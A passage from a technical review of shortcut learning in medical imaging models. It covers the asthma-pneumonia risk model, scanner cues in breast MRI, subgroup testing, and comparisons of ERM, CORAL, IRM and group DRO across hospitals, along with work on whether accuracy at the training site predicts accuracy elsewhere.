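In the same kind of test, by contrast, the Adelaide hip network had an AUC of 0.99 both on a random sample and after matching. Its developers had first trained a separate network to crop each X-ray to the hip joint, and had kept the image at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The Mount Sinai images were only 299 by 299, and the researchers had condensed each one to ten numbers before predicting fractures. This removed so much fine detail that the model may have had few signs of fracture to learn from. The Adelaide network also faced an easier test, because its patients all came from emergency departments and their records had fewer variables to match on.

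The Adelaide network therefore apparently didn't rely on the cues that the Mount Sinai model used, but it still missed about one in ten subtle fractures, so testing a model for one kind of weakness reveals little about others.

Badgeley and colleagues also measured what happens when a doctor combines such a model's score with facts the model has already used. They simulated the doctor with a formula that treats the image score and the patient's details as independent evidence. Its AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. Adding the hospital variables raised the AUCs to 0.90 and 0.91. These losses are small, but counting the same evidence twice mainly harms calibration, which AUC does not measure.

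The researchers accept that a fully automatic system could benefit from using these variables, and that nobody would then need to know whether it used them. That seems too generous for a system that moves to another hospital or stays in use after the local triage rules change.

### Asthma and deaths from pneumonia

In the best-known case, which involved no images, care affected the outcome the model had to predict. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of its datasets covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and listed 46 facts about each, such as age, heart rate and whether the patient had asthma.

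One method in the project produced readable rules, including one that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of death. This was true in the data because doctors considered these patients to be in such danger that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

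People with asthma therefore receive intensive care, survive because of it, and are labelled "low risk". If a hospital used the prediction to decide whom to admit, it would send people with asthma home without the treatment that had kept such patients alive.

Testing the model at other hospitals would not reveal this. The prediction that few asthmatic patients will die is correct at any hospital that sends them to intensive care. It becomes wrong only when the hospital acts on it, so using the model would itself cause the distribution shift. Caruana (2022) observes in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the same model suits a health insurer, who wants to predict outcomes under normal care, but needs repair before it guides treatment.

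Retellings often misidentify the model that learned the rule. Watson (2021), in *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, attributes it to a neural network trained on data from a large New York hospital. In Caruana and colleagues' account, the project involved several institutions, and the team found the rule in the rule-based system and a logistic regression. They only inferred that the neural networks must have learned it too, because the rule-based system had.

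The neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team nevertheless judged them too risky for patients and chose logistic regression, whose asthma weight they could change directly. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they worried more about similar patterns that nobody had found. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received intensive treatment, a network might rate pregnancy as protective.

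That worry seems to have been justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on the same data. It adds up a separate curve for each fact about the patient, plus a few for pairs of facts, and a doctor can inspect and redraw each one. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. It reproduced the asthma pattern and also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with a lower risk of death, possibly for the same reason. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract, reports that the researchers now believe the old neural network had also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system had not produced rules about them.

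More data of the same kind would not correct any of this. To measure how dangerous pneumonia is for untreated asthmatic patients, researchers would have to withhold treatment from some of them, which Caruana rules out as unethical. Removing asthma from the data may not be enough either, because the records also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which could partly stand in for it.

### Scanner strength in breast MRI

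Because cues in real data are mixed together, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) built *SpurBreast*, a dataset in which they controlled the link between cue and label. They started from breast MRI scans of more than 900 patients with invasive cancer at one university hospital. Each scan has about 250 slices, and the network has to identify the ones that contain a tumour.

For the main experiment, the researchers took the tumour slices in the training and validation sets only from 1.5-tesla scanners and the tumour-free slices only from 3-tesla scanners. The test set was a random selection of 150 patients without this link between field strength and tumours. They repeated the procedure with other features in place of field strength. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.

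| Feature linked to the label | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Scanner field strength | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Ethnicity | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Menopause | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Type of surgery planned | 0.70 | 0.74 |

In the field-strength experiment, the network had learned to label 1.5-tesla images as tumours and 3-tesla images as tumour-free. A vision transformer, a newer design, scored barely higher (0.55 on the test set), and ten repetitions with different patients gave much the same result.

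Planned surgery is the only item in the table that records a decision about care, and linking it to the label did little harm. Care produces a shortcut only if it changes the image or the label. The scans were taken before the operation, so the decision had probably not changed them in any way a network could detect.

Won and colleagues made the links hold in every case, which would be rare within one hospital, so their results show how badly a network can go wrong but not how often. They also note that people cannot tell a 1.5-tesla image from a 3-tesla one by eye, so the radiologist who spotted the missing chest drains could not have found this shortcut that way.

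### Finding the patients without the cue

Subgroup testing avoids a misleading average by scoring the model separately on patients with and without the cue. The patients without the cue should resemble those a doctor would use the model for. For pneumothorax, this means comparing sick and healthy people who have no drain. Developers need to label only the test images for the cue, which is far less work than relabelling the training set.

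But those labels seldom exist. The NIH collection has labels for 14 findings, and chest drains are not among them, so in 2019 a radiologist had to look for drains by eye. Badgeley and colleagues pointed out that the largest public radiology collections of the time lacked scanner settings and hospital variables, so nobody could have repeated their matching test on them. Hospitals record what they need for treatment and billing, and few had a reason to note whether a tube was visible in an image. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* states that data identifying each subgroup must be available, and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires subgroup results for approval. A developer can meet such a requirement by reporting results by age, sex and scanner make, without finding out that the model relies on drains.

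Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding the relevant groups. In schema completion, experts list the important subgroups in advance and label the test set accordingly. This allows a professional body to set a common standard, but it misses any subgroup the experts did not think of, and a new treatment can make the list obsolete. In error auditing, an expert reviews the model's mistakes and looks for a pattern, which is how the team discovered the problem with chest drains. This takes less labelling, but the expert has to recognise the pattern, and a rare subgroup may produce too few mistakes to reveal one.

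The third way is to let an algorithm search. The team clustered all the pneumothorax images by the network's internal representation of them and compared the clusters' error rates. Drains appeared in 84% of images in the low-error cluster and only 17% in the high-error one, so a person inspecting the two would probably have noticed the difference. The same method failed on MURA, where metal implants were about equally common in both clusters (26% and 29%).

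*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises a general objection to clustering. Training encourages a network to discard variation that does not help with its task, so the differences that cause its failures may be missing from the representation. This objection is weaker for shortcuts, because a network that relies on drains must encode them. It matters more when, for example, a slight change in image quality hides the disease. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that most training methods designed to protect the worst-off group assume the groups are already known, and proposes a method, CAPRA, for exposing subgroups when the data that would define them are missing.

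Small numbers limit all of these approaches. The Adelaide test set had 643 fractures, but only 38 were subtle. A sensitivity of 90% among those means about four misses, and the true figure could plausibly be between 76% and 96%. Splitting the subtle fractures again, by scanner or by department, would leave too few in each group for a useful estimate.

Boland and colleagues consider it impractical to label every cue that could act as a shortcut, because there are too many and hospitals keep records in different ways. Instead, they train one network on a small, hand-picked set of images without the shortcut, then train a second network to imitate it. This reduces the labelling, but whoever picks the images still has to know which shortcut to exclude.

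## Tumour detection across five hospitals: tests of training methods meant to fix the problem

Domain generalisation methods aim to remove shortcuts that nobody has identified. The developer supplies images labelled by hospital, and the training method favours patterns that are predictive at all the hospitals. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark of ten datasets for testing such methods. The medical one, Camelyon17-WILDS, consists of 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes to which breast cancer had spread, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals.

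Pathologists had outlined the tumours on every slide. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into overlapping patches of 96 by 96 pixels, and the network has to decide whether the central 32 by 32 pixels of a patch contain any tumour. Three hospitals supply the 302,436 training patches, a fourth supplies 34,904 for tuning, and a fifth supplies 85,054 for the final test. The researchers chose the fifth hospital because its patches looked the most different. Laboratories dye tissue to make cells visible, and earlier work had found that differences in this staining were the main source of variation between hospitals.

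### Standard training at the fifth hospital

Koh and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 ten times by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), changing only the random seed. Average accuracy was 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points across the ten runs.

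The 93.2% probably overstates accuracy on new patients, because the held-out patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, and neighbouring patches overlap. For a fairer comparison, Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the difficulty of classifying the fifth hospital's patches does not fully explain the low score.

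A difference in prevalence cannot explain the drop either. Half of the patches from each hospital contain tumour, so knowing the hospital does not help a network predict the label. This rules out the shortcut found in the pooled pneumonia data, but a network could still learn a shortcut within a hospital, because the researchers balanced the patches by hospital and not by slide. If one slide has a large tumour and an unusual tint, the tint predicts tumour. The drop also fits the feature-contamination account, in which a network learns the look of its training images even when that look is unrelated to the label.

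### Matching features across hospitals

CORAL, one of the methods Koh and colleagues tested, encourages the network's internal representations to have the same mean and covariance at every training hospital. Training minimises

average loss + λ · Σ (‖μ_a − μ_b‖² + ‖C_a − C_b‖²)

Here μ_a is the mean representation of the images from hospital a, and C_a is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the representation vary together. The sum covers all pairs of training hospitals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

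Adversarial training pursues the same goal with a second classifier that tries to identify the hospital from the representation. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, write the objective as

disease loss − λ · hospital loss

Training adjusts the second classifier to reduce the hospital loss, and the rest of the network to increase that loss while keeping the disease loss small. This encourages the network to discard information that reveals the hospital.

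Both methods require the hospital label of each training image, and both can remove signs of disease from the representations when prevalence differs between hospitals. In the invented two-hospital example, 34% of patients at A and 1% at B were sick. If the representations had the same distribution at both hospitals, any diagnostic rule based on them would flag the same share of patients at each. The error rates at the two hospitals would then add up to at least 33 percentage points, however clear the disease was on the images. Matching the representations separately among sick and healthy patients avoids this problem. The problem also doesn't arise in Camelyon17-WILDS, because its labels are balanced. But even perfect matching among three hospitals does not guarantee that images from another hospital will match.

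### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation φ for which the same last layer w is the best one at every hospital. If R_h is the average loss at hospital h, the method solves

minimise Σ_h R_h(w, φ), such that w minimises R_h(·, φ) at every h

The reasoning is that a real sign of disease should mean the same thing everywhere, while a spurious feature's link to the label varies. In practice, developers usually replace the strict condition with a penalty. The method works only if the spurious link differs between training hospitals. If they all mark suspicious moles with ink, the link between ink and melanoma looks invariant.

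Differences in prevalence can also make the condition favour the wrong features. In the two-hospital example, a patient with the lung finding has a 67% chance of being sick at A and 4% at B, so no single last layer based on the finding alone is best at both. But if the representation also contains hospital A's mark, one last layer can be best at both, because the weight on the mark can account for the difference in prior odds. IRM would then favour the shortcut. Reweighting the patients to give the two hospitals equal prevalence would fix this.

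### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst-off group:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

L_g(θ) is the average loss in group g for a network with parameters θ. A common algorithm for group DRO gives each group a weight, increases the weights of groups with high losses after each step, and then adjusts the network to lower the weighted loss. The groups can be hospitals or combinations such as "sick patients at hospital B". In the two-hospital example, the best predictor on the pooled data has an average loss of about 3.8 for sick patients at B and 0.01 for healthy patients there. Group DRO would therefore give the few sick patients at B much more weight, so a network that relied on the mark would have a high weighted loss.

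Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that group DRO is designed for test data that mix the training groups in new proportions, and that it usually needs a group label for every training example. A hospital with an unfamiliar stain is not a new mixture of the training hospitals, so a low worst-case loss in training does not guarantee a low loss there.

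### None of the three methods beat standard training

Koh and colleagues trained ten networks with each method. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Tested at | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 93.2 (5.2) | 93.7 (5.2) | 91.6 (7.7) | 95.4 (3.6) |
| Fourth hospital | 84.9 (3.1) | 85.5 (2.2) | 86.2 (1.4) | 86.2 (1.4) |
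| Fifth hospital | 70.3 (6.4) | 68.4 (7.3) | 64.2 (8.1) | 59.5 (7.7) |

With ten runs each, chance could easily explain the difference between group DRO and ERM at the fifth hospital. CORAL scored almost 11 points below ERM there, a gap too large to explain that way. CORAL and IRM had the highest accuracy at the fourth hospital and the lowest at the fifth, so a developer who chose a method by testing only at the fourth, an outside hospital, would have chosen badly. Tuning at the fourth hospital also selected the weakest available penalty for both methods.

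Koh and colleagues conclude that some networks do well at both the old and new hospitals, but that a developer cannot reliably identify them from the training and tuning data. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) uses accuracy at the fifth hospital to measure how well a model generalises to other hospitals, though one hospital chosen for looking unusual may not represent the rest.

The pattern was similar on the other datasets, except for a collection of online comments in which the network had to recognise toxic ones. There, group DRO raised the lowest accuracy for any demographic group from 56.0% to 70.0%. Those groups were all present in the training data, which is the situation group DRO was designed for.

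### DomainBed

An earlier, larger comparison reached a conclusion similar to the Camelyon17 result, which makes it less likely that the result reflects one odd dataset. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common framework for testing nine algorithms on seven collections of non-medical images. One collection contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, with each style treated as a separate domain. The study held out each domain in turn, trained on the rest and tried 20 random settings per algorithm. The whole process was repeated three times and required training 45,900 networks.

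ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy on the held-out domains. CORAL, the best alternative, averaged 67.2%, IRM 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. No method improved on ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules the researchers used to select the settings, although many papers had reported gains over ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version of ERM outperformed the best earlier results they had collected for four of the datasets, probably because they used a larger network, stronger image augmentation and careful tuning. They acknowledge that some of the competing methods might also improve with the same changes.

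Their results also depended heavily on how they selected settings. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colour is linked to the label differently in each domain, which is close to the problem IRM was designed for. When the researchers selected settings using held-out images from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. With labelled images from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. So IRM could produce a better network, but the researchers could not find the settings for it using only the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a domain generalisation method incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

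DomainBed and WILDS both recommend choosing models without data from the test domain, but their results differ on the best way to do so. In DomainBed, using held-out images from the training domains worked better than leaving out one training domain at a time. On the WILDS datasets, using a separate tuning domain worked as well as or better than using held-out images from the training domains. The WILDS datasets usually have many more domains, which may explain the difference.

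### Changing the stain

Methods designed for stained tissue have worked better. Stain augmentation randomly changes the colours of the training images, so a network that relies on a particular shade makes errors during training. Stain normalisation converts all images to a standard colour scheme before the network processes them. According to Koh and colleagues, a 2019 study by Tellez and colleagues found that specialised stain augmentation could close the gap between hospitals on a similar dataset made from the same slides.

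These methods do not need a hospital label for each image, but someone must know that the shade of the stain should not affect the diagnosis. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features, which helps if the developer happens to remove the ones that vary between domains. Changing the colours does not correct for differences between hospitals in patients' ages or in how common each cancer subtype is. Strong augmentation also removes any information about the disease that the colours carry. Koh and colleagues regard the general problem of making pathology models work across hospitals as unsolved.

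The WILDS leaderboard has a separate track for colour-specific methods and pre-trained networks, so that researchers can distinguish better general-purpose training methods from those that benefit from knowledge about staining. A hospital that wants a working product has no reason to make this distinction.

### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may also encode the real signs of disease but give them too little weight. If so, the developer can keep the representation and replace only the last layer, as with a probe, but train the new layer to predict the disease from data in which the shortcut and the disease are unrelated. For pneumothorax, this means data in which drains are equally common in patients with and without a collapsed lung.

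Retraining only the last layer takes little computation and relatively few images, because the layer has few weights. Müller and Berens list fine-tuning a trained network on reweighted examples among the established remedies. But someone has to know the shortcut and label it in the balanced set. The method also fails if the representation doesn't encode the disease well, or if the shortcut and the disease affect the same numbers in it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe neurons that respond to a sign of disease and to the scanner's tint together, and these would be hard to correct by reweighting.

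Kim and colleagues also use frozen features, but they train one network on all the sources and fit a separate last layer for each. They then train a classifier to do well under the worst plausible mixture of these layers' predictions, while allowing for small changes in the new site's images. The method needs unlabelled images from the new site and outperformed other methods when these were scarce. The tests used digits and standard datasets with built-in spurious correlations, such as birds on misleading backgrounds, but no medical images.

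### Disentanglement and rebalancing

Disentanglement splits the internal representation into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for a known confounder, such as the patient's sex. The network predicts each label from its own part, and training minimises

average of the two prediction losses + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

D measures the statistical dependence between the parts. If training succeeds, the disease part carries no information about the confounder.

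Müller and Berens compared several choices of D with adversarial training, ERM and simple rebalancing, which repeats examples from the rare combinations of disease and confounder. One task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. They selected the training images so that sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of them, then tested the networks on images with no such link and on images with the link reversed. The last column shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the part of the representation used for the disease, where 50% is ideal.

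| Method | AUC, no link | AUC, reversed link | Sex readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

Distance correlation and mutual information measure dependence and equal zero only when the parts are independent. Here, the best disentanglement methods clearly beat ERM, but rebalancing alone came within 0.01 of them, a gap well below the variation between runs. The rebalanced network still encoded sex to some degree but did not rely on it much, which is another reason not to judge a network by a probe alone.

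Disentanglement helped more on a second task, detecting small deposits called drusen in retinal scans, where the confounder was an artificial noise filter. When the link between the filter and drusen was reversed, the AUC was 0.74 for ERM, 0.90 for rebalancing and 0.98 for distance correlation combined with rebalancing. A third measure, maximum mean discrepancy, separated the two parts poorly, probably because it only pushes them towards the same distribution, which they can share even when they contain identical information.

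Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025), in *MIMM-X*, extended the mutual-information approach to several confounders at once. In their brain MRI experiment, the network had to tell younger people from older ones, and the confounders were sex and which of two large studies, one British and one German, had supplied the scan. The second confounder brings this experiment closer to the problem of hospital signatures. When the links between both confounders and age were reversed in the test data, accuracy was 27.2% for the baseline, 81.9% for rebalancing and 82.8% for MIMM-X. With no links, rebalancing reached 87.3% and MIMM-X 82.6%. On chest X-rays, the two methods were within 0.1 points of each other in one experiment. In another, MIMM-X was ahead by 0.8 points on the reversed test and by 1.5 points on the test with no links. Fay and colleagues point out that rebalancing more than tripled the training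 set in the MRI experiment, which slowed training.

These results are better than those in DomainBed, but the problem was easier. The developer knew the confounder, had a label for it on every training image and made its link to the disease unusually strong. In a test with handwritten digits, Müller and Berens found little benefit over ERM when the link held in 85% of cases or fewer. They took their test images from the same collections as their training images, with the proportions changed, and Fay and colleagues also trained and tested on the same collections. The studies therefore show that developers can remove a known shortcut, often by simple means, but they don't overturn the finding that ERM is hard to beat at an unfamiliar site.

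### Corrections for race, sex and age at other hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a correction for a known attribute still works at another hospital. They started from the finding that networks can identify a patient's race from medical images. According to *Drop the shortcuts*, Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that a network could do this from chest X-rays with exceptional accuracy. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, reports AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 for medical images. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, points out that removing race from the patient's record therefore does not hide it from a network. Networks can still identify race after researchers alter the images to hide obvious clues from the anatomy or the equipment. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical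 imaging* reports that a newer chest X-ray model encodes much more demographic information than radiologists can see.

A network that can detect race might use it as a shortcut for disease. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection. The networks covered four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes (age, race, sex, and race and sex combined) and six training methods, including group DRO and adversarial training. For three tasks, they measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients the network missed. For the fourth, recognising X-rays without any finding, they used the difference in the share of sick patients the network labelled healthy.

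At the hospital that supplied the training data, networks trained in the standard way missed cases of enlarged heart at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those under 40. Group DRO and adversarial training could close this gap with little loss of AUC. However, on the task of recognising X-rays without any finding, networks with smaller gaps in error rates between groups had larger gaps in calibration.

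The researchers then tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals. Networks with a higher AUC in Boston generally had a higher AUC elsewhere too, but networks that were fairer in Boston were not consistently fairer elsewhere. The correlation between fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere was 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of race and sex, meaning that networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5.

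So a developer who picks the fairest network in Boston may pick one of the less fair ones for another hospital. Only two of the six X-ray collections in the study record race, so the external results for race probably depend on a single comparison, between Boston and Stanford. The results for age and sex rest on more comparisons.

Yang and colleagues found that the networks encoding the least demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals. This is a useful rule for choosing among trained networks, but it doesn't prove that the encoding caused the unfairness, and in the skin-disease network studied by Brown and colleagues it probably didn't. In *Drop the shortcuts*, image augmentation improved fairness and made demographic attributes harder for networks to detect, so developers may be able to reduce the encoding without a specialised training objective.

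### What the training data cannot settle

None of these methods can tell from the training data which of several equally good features to use, and the network that sorted stars and moons by position had the same limit. Suppose a colour and a cell shape predict tumour equally well at every training hospital. At a new hospital, perhaps only the shape still works, while at another only the colour does. A method that uses data only from the training hospitals produces the same network in both cases, so the network cannot suit both new hospitals.

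The choice must therefore rest on an assumption about what will stay the same. ERM assumes the new images follow the old distribution. CORAL assumes a good representation has the same mean and covariance everywhere, and IRM assumes the best last layer is the same everywhere. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call such assumptions untestable because no data from the new domain are available during training. A developer with data from several hospitals can check whether an assumption holds among them, but not whether it will hold at the next one.

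A pathologist knows to rely on shape rather than colour, because the shade depends on how the laboratory stained the tissue. Stain augmentation uses this knowledge, so it can succeed where general methods fail. Rebalancing likewise depends on someone knowing that sex should not determine the diagnosis of effusion. There may be no expert with comparable knowledge of a scanner's noise pattern, or of a cue that no one has noticed.

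### Retraining at the new hospital

Labelled images from the new hospital provide the missing information directly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make a similar point about the benchmark in which models trained on other kinds of picture have to classify cartoons. They argue that anyone who really wanted to classify cartoons would collect and label a few. In the Camelyon17 experiment, adding one slide from the fifth hospital to the training data, about 6% of that hospital's patches (roughly 5,000), raised accuracy on its other nine slides by almost 12 points, while none of the three general methods raised it.

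However, the gain was unreliable. The standard deviation across the ten runs was 9.8 points with the extra slide and 6.3 without it. Thousands of patches from one slide come from one patient and were stained in one batch, so they contain much less information than the same number of patches from many patients.

The largest burden is expert time, because a pathologist has to outline the tumours on each new slide. Only 50 of the 1,000 slides in the original CAMELYON17 collection have such outlines. The hospital also needs a second set of labelled images, from other patients, to test the retrained network, because the old test results no longer apply. For a rare disease, a small hospital may not have enough cases for both sets.

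A hospital with only a few labelled images could use them to choose between existing networks instead of retraining one. Koh and colleagues' ten ERM networks differed only in their random seed, yet their accuracy at the fifth hospital varied widely, so testing them on a small local sample could be enough to avoid the worst. This takes less data than training, but it cannot help if every network does badly.

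Local retraining can also teach a network local shortcuts. For example, a network retrained at Mount Sinai could learn to rely on the different makes of X-ray machine in the hospital's wards and emergency department. It would pass a test on new Mount Sinai patients, but the shortcut would fail when the hospital replaced its machines. The hospital would then have to collect labels and retrain the network again.

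A hospital can retrain in time only if it notices that performance has dropped. The 2023 preprint *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, by Yang and colleagues, suggests that monitoring a model's accuracy and fairness in use may be more valuable than guarantees given in advance. Monitoring also requires confirmed diagnoses, so the hospital has to keep paying for them even when the network is working well.

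## Whether higher accuracy at home means higher accuracy elsewhere

General-purpose training methods rarely beat standard training at an unfamiliar hospital, so the best available remedy may be a better network trained the standard way. This optimistic view rests on results from thousands of models. Among models trained on the same data, those with higher accuracy on new in-distribution images usually have higher accuracy on out-of-distribution images too. If this pattern holds for hospitals, a developer can pick the model with the best internal score and expect it to do best elsewhere, without collecting outside labels.

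### Accuracy on the line

For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on unfamiliar data against its accuracy on familiar data.

Both axes use a probit scale, which puts an accuracy p at position Φ⁻¹(p). Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so 50% sits at 0, 84% at 1 and 97.7% at 2. The scale spreads out the high accuracies, which would otherwise bunch together near 100%. On these axes, the points often fell close to a straight line:

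Φ⁻¹(outside accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(home accuracy) + b

A model that did equally well in both places would lie on the diagonal, where a is 1 and b is 0. If the line is below the diagonal, models lose accuracy on the unfamiliar data, but the loss is predictable and their ranking stays the same. For example, if a is 1 and b is −0.5, a model with 90% accuracy at home has 78% outside, and one with 99% has 97%, so raising accuracy at home also shrinks the drop.

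The line fit closely, explaining 99.6% of the variation for 219 models trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on ImageNet-V2, a new set collected in nearly the same way. For 162 models that classify satellite images, tested on pictures from later years, it explained 98.4%. On CIFAR-10, another standard collection of small photographs, changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind only moved it along the line.

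Taori and colleagues had reported such lines in 2020 for ImageNet models on several other collections. Miller and colleagues write that earlier work had also tried many techniques for making models robust, and that on several of these shifts these techniques did no better than standard training, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found for domain generalisation methods. Yang and colleagues' tests of Boston chest X-ray networks at other hospitals provide some support for the pattern in medicine.

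Miller and colleagues also offer a partial explanation. In their mathematical model, the two classes are round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. At the new site, the distance between the clouds is multiplied by α and their spread by γ, and their centres move in a random direction. With so many dimensions, that direction is almost perpendicular to the one a given classifier uses, so the movement barely affects the classifier's accuracy. The accuracies of linear classifiers then lie close to a line with slope α/γ.

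The proof assumes that the shift in the data is unrelated to the classifier. If an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift, the line relating accuracy at home to accuracy elsewhere can disappear. The proof also doesn't apply to a change of scanner if all the models have learned to rely on traces of the old one, because the change then affects a feature they share.

### Exceptions and inverse correlations

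In the only medical dataset that Miller and colleagues studied, accuracy at home and accuracy elsewhere did not have a linear relationship. The dataset, Camelyon17-WILDS, contains lymph-node patches from five hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy at home ranged from about 50% to 95% at the outside hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, and strong image augmentation only reduced it. The linear relationship also did not hold under some artificial changes, such as adding random noise to small photographs. Miller and colleagues advise against working only on in-distribution accuracy.

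In Camelyon17, accuracy at home was a poor predictor of accuracy elsewhere, but the two were not inversely related. Wenzel and colleagues later likewise reported no case in which models that were more accurate at home did worse elsewhere, and recommended that practitioners who want robustness focus on in-distribution error. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) dispute both the finding and the recommendation.

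Teney and colleagues took ten networks that the WILDS team had trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer, for between one and ten passes through the data. With ten random seeds per network, this gave 1,000 classifiers. Within nearly every network, the classifiers that were more accurate at home were less accurate at the outside hospital. The differences at home were small, so the team also trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty that pushed each one to use different features. These covered a wider range of accuracy. Home and outside accuracy rose together up to a point, after which outside accuracy fell as home accuracy kept rising. They also found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

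They think the way earlier studies chose their models hid the pattern. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. A researcher who keeps only the model with the best home score would also miss a trade-off, because the models needed to detect it are discarded before the outside test.

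This is good evidence that inverse correlations exist, but the clearest ones on Camelyon17 come from last layers that the researchers deliberately made different from each other. Teney and colleagues say they cannot estimate how common inverse correlations are. They also prove that adding a spurious feature to a linear model can lower the error at home and raise it elsewhere, if the feature's link to the label changes enough.

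### How much the shortcut has to change

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that in most popular benchmarks, the spurious feature's link to the label does not change enough. They call a benchmark misspecified if its shift does not make the spurious correlation harmful, because such a benchmark cannot test whether a method has removed the shortcut. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, states that for a test to be useful, the spurious feature's link to the label must reverse out of distribution, or the feature's signal must become weak enough relative to its noise.

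An invented example puts this into symbols. Let y be +1 for a sick patient and −1 for a healthy one, with both equally common. A network adds a lung score to w times a shortcut score and predicts disease if the sum is positive. The lung score averages m·y at every hospital, with random noise of standard deviation 1. At a new hospital, the shortcut score averages k·y, with independent noise of standard deviation σ. If both kinds of noise are normally distributed, the network's accuracy there is

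Φ((m + w·k) / √(1 + w²σ²))

A network that uses only the lungs has an accuracy of Φ(m). The shortcut therefore does harm when

w·k < m·(√(1 + w²σ²) − 1)

If w is positive, so is the right-hand side. The condition then holds whenever the link reverses (k is negative), and also when k is positive but small. Let m, w and σ all equal 1, and let k be 1 at the hospital that supplied the training data.

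| Shortcut signal k | Accuracy with lungs only | Accuracy with lungs and shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 84% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 80% |
| −1 (reversed) | 84% | 50% |

In the second row, the network with the shortcut loses five points when it is used at another hospital, as many diagnostic models do, but it still beats the network without the shortcut. A benchmark built from such a hospital would show accuracy on the line, and a method that removed the shortcut would appear to fail. The shortcut hurts performance only when k falls below about 0.41.

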